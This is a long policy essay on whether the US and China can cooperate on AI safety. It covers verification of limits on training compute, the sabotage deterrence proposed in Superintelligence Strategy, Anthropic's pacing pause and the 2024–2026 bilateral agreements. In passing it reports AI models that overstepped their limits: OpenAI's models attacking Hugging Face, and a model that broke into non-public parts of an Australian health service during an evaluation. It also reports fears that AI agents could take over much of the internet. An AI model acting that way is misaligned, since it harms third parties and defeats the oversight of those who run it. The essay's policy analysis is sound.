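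*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of joint research. The research could advance the most powerful AI everywhere or help a rival catch up. It could also expose secrets about other things, such as weak points in a country's power grid, or let a partner do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper then assesses four areas of research against these risks.

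| Area | What rivals would work on | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim about AI, such as how much computing power went into training a model | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's equipment and security, or a partner might build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Written procedures, such as what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it | Governments might push for standards that favour their own companies |
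| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | Either side might use them to build more powerful AI, or tamper with them |
| Evaluation | Tests of what AI systems can do | Ways of getting the best performance out of a model in a test also make it more useful, and tests of cyber or biological skills can involve secrets |

Verification and protocols were rated the best areas for cooperation because they create little new knowledge about how to build AI. A verification method tests a claim a developer has already made, and a protocol records what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals develop verification tools in public and pay people who find flaws in them, which would make it harder to hide a way to cheat. Joint work would also give each side more confidence in the tools, as it did when American and Soviet scientists measured each other's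 nuclear tests in 1988.

The researchers ranked the areas by judgement, without measurements of how much capability had leaked through past projects. They also found exceptions, such as software for running tests, which is much less sensitive than the tests for dangerous skills. None of the four areas covers the research Hinton had in mind, which is how to make AI benevolent. That research would change how developers train AI, and training is where reinforcement learning from human feedback produced its spillover. Cooperation in the safest areas would therefore help governments check an agreement or report an accident, but would do little to solve the problem of control.

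Scientists already share some of the harder research by publishing it. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 Chinese researchers overtook British ones as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by scientists from several countries, describes a somewhat broader range of work that rivals can share, including risk evaluations, verification and standards. It compares the situation to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety. The comparison is slightly too optimistic, since neither company fears that the other will use safer aeroplanes against it.

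*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* applies Ding's distinction between simple and complex safety devices to proposals for an AI version of the permissive action link. A rule that people must approve certain actions can be explained in one sentence, but if safety depends on details of how a company trained its model, sharing the method means sharing some of the company's most valuable secrets.

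The illustrative game gives a rough test of when sharing is worthwhile. Suppose both sides are building, each with a 3 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and A finds a method that cuts the chance to 1 percent. If A gives the method to B, A's expected loss falls by 0.4, because a catastrophe in B's laboratory would hurt A too. A should share the method unless its spillover would strengthen B enough to harm A by more than 0.4, which is 8 percent of the value of building alone without the danger. If A thought B's chance was 15 percent and the method would cut it to 5, sharing would be worth 2, and A could tolerate a much larger spillover. Hinton is therefore right that a frightened government would be glad to share, even with a rival.

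The side that receives a safety method also has to use it. Soviet doctors wanted to use Sabin's vaccine because it protected Soviet children, and developers on both sides would want a safety method that also improved their models. But if a method slowed developers down or made their AI less capable, those who skipped it would gain an advantage over those who used it. Governments would then face the same problem as with weapons, and would need a way to check that the other side was using the method and not just receiving it.

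Safety methods could also remove the fear that keeps governments from building, as critics worried nuclear locks would. In the game, both sides hold back when building carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for each side that builds, so there is no risk. If a shared method cuts that chance to 3 percent, both build, and the total chance of catastrophe rises from zero to about 6 percent. This objection would matter a great deal if fear were stopping the United States and China from building, but their companies are already building more powerful AI every year. For now, a method that made either side's systems safer would reduce the danger to both.

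## Limits on training powerful AI

Two governments could share all their safety methods and still build AI as fast as before. The proposals that most resemble arms control would limit AI development itself. The most capable models are trained on thousands of specialised chips, which work together for weeks or months to set the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and very large runs are hard to hide.

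In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research. They wrote in their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic has similarly said that a meaningful pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

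### What an agreement would cover

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, has also studied the 1963 inspection dispute. He works through a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on listed types of chip. This is a weaker bargain than a cap on the size of runs, because neither side would have to stop building. Daley thinks governments might still want it, because without warning of a rival's advance they may have to pay for an emergency effort to catch up.

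Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations. A company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A site with only 10,000 of these chips, running at the same speed, would need about 290 days to reach the limit. Inspectors who knew a site had so few chips could therefore rule out a breach there for months at a time without reading any code.

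Each thing they might count would also tell them something else.

| What the agreement counts | How the other side could check | What else the check might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inventories, compared with records from the few companies that make them | How quickly a country could gather computing power in an emergency, and where it runs short |
| Electricity and cooling | Satellite images and power records | Which sites are busy, and how often they break down |
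| Computation in one run | Data-centre logs, or chips that certify their own use | How often a laboratory runs experiments, and how it organises training |

In Daley's scheme, national law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly controlled technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would have to take part, because otherwise either side could train its models abroad.

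### One data centre, many uses

AI as a whole falls in the dead zone with cyber weapons and biotechnology by Vaynman and Volpe's two measures. Distinguishability is low because the same model can serve a hospital or an intelligence agency. Integration is high and rising because companies and armed forces are adopting AI for many kinds of work.

A limit on training runs avoids part of the first problem because it would apply to every large run, so inspectors would need to know a run's size but not its purpose. However, governments would give up civilian benefits along with military ones, which the missile treaties did not require. Inspectors would also have to tell training apart from other work that data centres do on the same chips, such as answering users' questions.

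Civilian and military uses are harder to separate. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He places large clusters somewhere between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon.

Many researchers compare advanced chips to enriched uranium, because both are scarce and a country needs them to build the dangerous technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes one such proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and withhold key inputs from countries that did not join. The comparison works for scarcity, but AI is more integrated into the rest of the economy than nuclear power is, so an inspector in a large data centre might learn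 much more about other industries than a reactor inspector does.

### Better monitoring is also better spying

Satellites, sensors and automated analysis let governments verify more from a distance, but Daley argues that they also help the inspecting side learn things the agreement doesn't cover. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use can show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and combining them with satellite images, hiring and publications might show when its next model is due. The inspected government also has to worry about what future AI systems could extract from data its rival has stored.

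In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's model, which used made-up numbers, inspections had to catch cheating at least 37.5 percent of the time to deter it, but revealed too many secrets if they caught it more than 50 percent of the time. Suppose that detection and the loss of secrets both rise in proportion to access. A new tool that doubles what inspectors detect from a given amount of access, but triples the secrets they learn, lowers the ceiling from 50 percent to 33. That is below the 37.5 percent needed for deterrence, so no agreement is possible even though detection has improved. If the tool doubled detection without increasing the loss of secrets, the ceiling would rise to 100 percent, leaving plenty of room for an agreement.

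A lot depends on whether engineers can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, which Daley calls filterability. He holds that the inspected side must be able to check what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, because promises to ignore what they see are not enough. Cryptography may help, because a chip could in principle certify that a training run stayed below the limit without disclosing how the company trained the model. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of sensitive information in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Spies could also combine the filtered data with what they had learned elsewhere.

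Daley expects the difficulties to worsen one another. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. As with the seismologists in 1963, no instrument can settle how much doubt is acceptable. Daley proposes that the two sides test the monitoring tools together before either has fixed its position. The precedent is an international group of seismologists who spent two decades developing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

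### A limit that goes out of date

Governments fear a model's abilities, and computation is only a proxy for them. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, after three years a run just under the limit produces a model that would have taken eight times as much computation when the limit was set. The 1972 limits on missile launchers had a similar gap, since each side could put more warheads on each missile. Daley adds that developers can improve a model without a new training run by giving it more computation to reason with when it answers.

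A cheat might also split one training run between several sites or companies. In the example above, ten sites with 10,000 chips each could together do the work of the large site. Each would appear to comply on its own, so inspectors would have to decide which computations were part of the same run.

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, thinks talk of agreements on AI is premature. Missile export controls rely on figures for range and payload, and he doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to set figures that would last. He also warns that in talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Any single limit on AI training would also favor one side. A cap above what Chinese companies can afford to train would bind only American ones, while a freeze at present levels would preserve an American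 lead, as the missile freeze proposed in 1964 would have done.

The last practical difficulty is time. A missile silo takes many months to build, so the other side can respond before it is ready. The training run in the example takes 90 days, and afterwards the model is a file that anyone can copy. If inspectors find a forbidden run only after it has finished, they are too late to prevent it. Daley therefore wants chips to report during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that rise in steps, such as closer inspection followed by a loss of access to the other side's market.

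### Whether the leader would stop

Daley concedes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", so even perfect instruments would be useless if one side preferred to win. His declarations would appeal to two governments that each expected the other to keep up. But if a large enough lead in AI brought lasting dominance, the leading country would have no reason to give the warnings that the country behind wanted.

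In their Lawfare article *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) favour a truce in a close race. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent starts at the beginning. If both start at the beginning, they should agree to call off the race, because each gives up an uncertain prize to avoid an even chance of death.

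Goldstein and Salib take seriously the objection that AI development has no finish line and that a longer lead may be worth disproportionately more. In their example, AI that is 5 percent better than a rival's might bring an extra 5 percent of world output, and AI that is 10 percent better might bring an extra 20 percent. Those figures fit a prize that grows with the square of the lead, in which case the first point of lead brings only 0.2 percent of world output, while going from 10 points to 11 brings 4.2 percent. They conclude that rivals who are level gain the least from extra effort, and so have the least to lose from a truce.

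The same calculation suggests that a tie is fragile. If one side's gain is the other's loss, a country that is 10 points behind gains 3.8 by narrowing the gap to 9, so it has nearly as much reason to race as the leader does. A small lead gained by luck could therefore start a race that neither side thought worthwhile while they were tied.

Dario Amodei draws the opposite conclusion about a close race. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the two countries were level at every stage, "there will be basically nothing preventing both sides" from pressing on, given how much AI is worth to their economies and armed forces. But he was describing what would happen without an agreement, while Goldstein and Salib compare racing with having one, and both claims are true in the weapons game.

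Amodei disagrees with Goldstein and Salib about what to do first. His company, Anthropic, has argued that tighter American policy could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that such a lead would help engage Chinese experts on safety. Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to start cooperating now. They suggest a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal control, which would give both countries the best models at the same time. Each government would still have to check that the other was not secretly running a better laboratory, so the plan would need much of the same monitoring as a cap.

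The case for a decisive lead has become stronger in one respect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could become very large. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a better model isn't enough to produce drones, which also require minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. This is a good reason to doubt that a model alone could win a conventional war, but the objection is weaker for cyberattacks, which need few factories.

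Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, is also evidence that secrets leak. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes how the philosopher Toby Ord used this case to argue that, even with the project's level of security, key ideas about AI would get out and rivals would stay close behind. A government that believed him would value a lead less and an agreement more.

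### Sabotage in place of an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose another way to stop a rival from seeking dominance, which is to threaten to sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* lists methods that range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to sabotage its attempt.

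In the weapons game, suppose A builds while B holds back, and B's sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. Suppose also that success returns A to its payoff of 3 under mutual restraint, and that the damage lowers this by 2. Building is then worth 5 − 4*s* to A, so A does better to hold back if *s* is above one half. This is the same condition as for inspectors backed by a penalty of 4. So a saboteur has to find the project as reliably as an inspector would, and also succeed in damaging it.

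B must also be willing to carry out its threat. Successful sabotage raises B's payoff from 0 to 3, so an attempt with even odds of success is worth 1.5 on average. B would attempt it only if it expected A's retaliation to lower its payoff by less than 1.5, and retaliation for bombing a data centre could lower it by far more.

Threatening to sabotage AI training lacks some of the advantages of nuclear deterrence. A government knows when a missile has hit it, but a training run can fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government might blame its rival. Sabotage also only delays training, because a company can restart from a saved copy of the model. The plan still requires cooperation, since it calls for clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, openness about data centres, and siting them away from cities. Two governments that could agree on all of this would be close to agreeing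 to declare their training runs.

The threat of attack would probably work best as a reason to sign a better agreement. Katzke and Futerman treat an attack by a frightened rival as one of the dangers of racing, and Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a suggestion by Seth Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. This would make data centres safer, but it would also protect a country that was racing.

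### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Daley draws methods from nuclear history but warns against expecting the same strategic situation. Some missile treaties rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, meaning each side could destroy the other no matter who struck first. Beyond a certain number, extra warheads added little. Nobody knows of a level of AI beyond which further progress stops mattering, so neither side can feel that it has enough.

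A closer parallel is the early attempt to control nuclear technology, before the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which countries would hand all dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came later, when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep newcomers out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would be.

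Another difference is that private companies own most advanced AI and sell it to the public, while governments own their missiles. Governments can cut up missiles in front of witnesses, as they did under the INF Treaty, but no inspector can confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model. AI also changes faster than missiles did, and experts disagree far more about how dangerous it is. These differences are a reason to treat the missile treaties as a guide to the problems of verifying an AI agreement, but a poor guide to how willing governments would be to sign one.

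### Anthropic slows down alone

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development because of the speed of progress and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He feared that a more capable group of AI agents with similarly bad motives could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff with access like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries then agree on common limits to the speed of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of some other large AI companies supported the call.

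Bauschard reports that Amodei thought democracies should slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because China could otherwise pull ahead and "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei also expected Chinese projects to run risks of losing control of AI that American companies were trying to prevent. Bauschard sees a contradiction in fearing both that AI will escape its makers and that it will obey Beijing, but these are different dangers, and a government can reasonably fear both.

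In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a full pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the largest stage of the training run, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

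Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a far smaller effect. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A treaty that delayed single large training runs but left research alone might have as little effect.

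Amodei also proposed a measure that may do more, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period.

| Waiting period | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days for superintelligence |

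*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so the two sets of figures are not independent. Gould and Bostock attribute the small delay to researchers continuing to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in fog.

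Outsiders also have trouble judging what Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The embedded evaluators might be able to answer that, but a Chinese official could not tell from the announcement.

Some people think the United States could accept more restraint than this. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that the country would keep its lead after a month's pause, and another contributor there notes that a leading Chinese model of October 2026 was about six months behind on one index of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. By contrast, Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift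 to China* that the plan would help China. *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that President Trump also played down calls for regulation.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger. But if, by his own figures, American companies lead by 6 to 12 months and should slow down by no more than their lead, slowing down alone would gain them at most a year and leave them with no lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious. Lifland would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

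Amodei would also lengthen the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry saw the September essay as further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while calling for restrictions to slow China down. Beijing had an obvious interest in this complaint, but it is much like the Soviet one about the Baruch Plan. Chip restrictions might give American companies another year to be careful, but they would also give China a reason to suspect any limit that Washington then proposed.

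## US–China agreements on AI, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other about accidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. None of their agreements limits the training of AI models. Most have no joint text. Each government publishes its own account of a meeting, and the accounts don't always match.

| Meeting | What came out of it | Kind of cooperation |
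|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | None yet |
| Lima, November 2024 | People will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Mutual restraint in form, closer to a shared safety measure in practice |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New talks, and a planned protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | Action against an external hazard |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Shared safety measure |
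| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action, according to the American side | Mutual restraint, if it limits anything |

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. One reason was a mismatch between the delegations. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the mismatch to different aims, with Beijing seeing the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate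 talks had once done, and Washington wanting a specialised channel for managing risk.

The two sides still brought up their rivalry in Geneva. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the 2026 talks, calls this still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It is mutual restraint because each side promised not to let AI make that decision. But few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine, and the United States had already adopted the same rule as its own policy in 2022.

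The Lima statement's promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons does have some substance. A government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders has a reason to automate its retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter partly for that purpose, though it seems to have kept a few officers in the chain. The statement rules out removing humans from the decision entirely. It leaves each side free to use AI to interpret radar signals or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide may have little else to go on. Neither government can check the other's command software, and neither would let the other try. The promise holds because both leaders would want humans to make the decision even if they had not promised it.

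The Geneva talks stopped after the American presidency changed hands, and the State Department post whose holder had helped lead them disappeared. The annual meetings between the American and Soviet navies, by contrast, continued through several presidencies. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI.

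### The Washington summit

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two delegations planned a protocol to stop "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Of everything the two governments have discussed, this comes closest to cooperation against a disease. But Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in an interview that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance", and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because of that lead. China's list of what the two leaders agreed in September does not include the protocol.

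Bessent led the American side in talks that September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described them as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the officials would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier, or most advanced, model. On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he left chip export controls out of the proposal.

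Four days later Trump said that he wanted to leave AI where it was and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi called for safeguards at the same summit.

The White House announced the result late on Friday 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, which lists a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes both promises as the seventh of eight items. The wording is almost the same, except that the Chinese version uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI".

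According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list does not include this agreement. Researchers use the term for AI far more capable than people, which nobody has announced, while Trump uses it for AI in general. An "SI incident" could therefore mean any serious fault in a model now on sale, or only a disaster caused by a kind of AI that nobody has yet announced.

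Xinhua also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum isn't about AI, but officers would need it if an AI accident looked like the start of an attack.

### What an alert would have to contain

The incident channel is a shared safety measure like the Cold War hotline, and it requires each side to give up about as little. It is much vaguer than the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which listed the events that required a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which AI incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the two governments had not announced who would staff the channel or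 what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

A recent accident shows how much the definition would have to settle. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that patient records were exposed. The victim was an American ally, and the Chinese government had no obvious stake in the matter. Yet Chinese officials would surely want to know that an American model was breaking into foreign government systems, and American officials might prefer that they not find out.

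A government also has to know about an accident before it can report one. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its models were doing. If the channel had existed then, the White House would have had nothing to send for most of that time. The channel will work only as well as each country's rules requiring companies to report accidents to their government, and neither announcement mentions any such rules.

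A government deciding whether to send an alert might rate the harm of being wrongly blamed for an attack at 50, and the harm of admitting an accident, in embarrassment and lost secrets, at 2. If alerts always convinced the other side, sending one would be worthwhile whenever the chance of wrongful blame was above 4 percent. If they convinced the other side only half the time, that threshold would rise to 8 percent. Governments would therefore send fewer alerts through a channel that the other side was less likely to believe.

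A country may not believe the other's alert, because a spy whose operation has been discovered can also say it was an accident. An alert is most convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, since no spy would give away an operation that was still working. The other side then needs details it can test, such as which addresses the system used and how to shut it out. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Alerting each other to minor accidents would give each side a record of honest alerts by which to judge the next one.

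### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices at their next meeting for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Such exchanges would also be shared safety measures, though sharing test methods carries more risk of capability spillover than the channel does.

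Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. The official Chinese account from Xinhua, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports much less. In it, Xi asks both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", and Trump calls for cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". It doesn't include the phrase "minimum guardrails" or any promise about military AI. On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump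 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The account of the military promise comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him stating it in three ways: people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

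These are very different promises. The American Phalanx gun, which defends warships against missiles, has been able to pick its targets and fire by itself since about 1980. The first wording would forbid that. If 30 drones will reach a ship within a minute, an officer who must approve every shot has two seconds for each drone, and a rival whose guns need no approval has a serious advantage. If this is what the presidents meant, they have agreed to real mutual restraint, which both navies would strongly dislike. The third wording requires almost nothing, because no government is planning to let software start a war by itself. A general could order an offensive, leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, and still comply.

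Stricter promises are harder to verify. An observer can see that a drone hit a truck but not whether a person approved the strike, and a software setting can switch approval on or off in seconds. In the weapons game, restraint is the better choice only when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds 2. If the chance of detection were 2 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 100, 20 times what a side gains from building alone. No government could impose a penalty that large over a drone setting. A strict promise would then have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, while a loose one would last because nobody wants to break it.

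Neither government has explained how the promise would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Chip controls in the same weeks

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips. China could already buy only weaker chips, but Chinese companies had been renting time on better ones in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that the new limits also cover chips in those data centres. After the summit, Bessent said that remote access had been curtailed.

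The new limits could slow Chinese AI more than anything the two governments have agreed, because none of their agreements restricts computing power. But Washington imposed the limits on Beijing, so it gave up little except some sales, and Beijing has strong reason to evade them.

Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip that the American company Nvidia may sell them under licence, because China is building its own chip industry. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If it catches up, an inspector checking a future limit on AI training could no longer compare a Chinese data centre's inventory with foreign sales records, since the chips would have been made in China.

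Bessent's decision to leave chips out of the incident proposal probably made the channel possible. Acid rain negotiators did something similar when they let the Soviet Union hide where its power stations were. But the omission has a drawback, because access to chips is one of the few things Washington could offer in return for real Chinese restraint. Brookings lists the connection to chip controls among the questions the dialogue still has to settle. For now, American officials treat chips as part of the AI race, and Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing in that race is to beat China.

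### Whether the danger can be described apart from the rivalry

Bessent insisted on CNBC that the military promise had "nothing to do with competition". He is right about the loosest wording, because a war that software started by mistake would hurt both countries, but wrong about the strict wording, because whoever keeps the promise fights more slowly. He also undercut his claim in the same interview by saying that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models that attackers are using in cyberattacks.

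Chinese officials describe the relationship differently. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, explained in September that "fairness" between the two countries meant rejecting zero-sum games and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This description also suits China, since the country that is behind would naturally like the leader to agree to those terms.

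One way to keep the rivalry out is to limit the subjects. A commentator named Teng, quoted by China Daily, suggests cooperating only on AI-enabled cybercrime, attacks by non-state groups, crisis communication, safety testing and the protection of critical infrastructure. He calls this "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession. Most of the list fits that description, and nothing on it directly limits either side's weapons. Critical infrastructure is harder, because American officials have accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American power and water systems to prepare for a war. Protecting the grid from criminals is work on a common hazard, but protecting it from each other would require both governments to give up a weapon.

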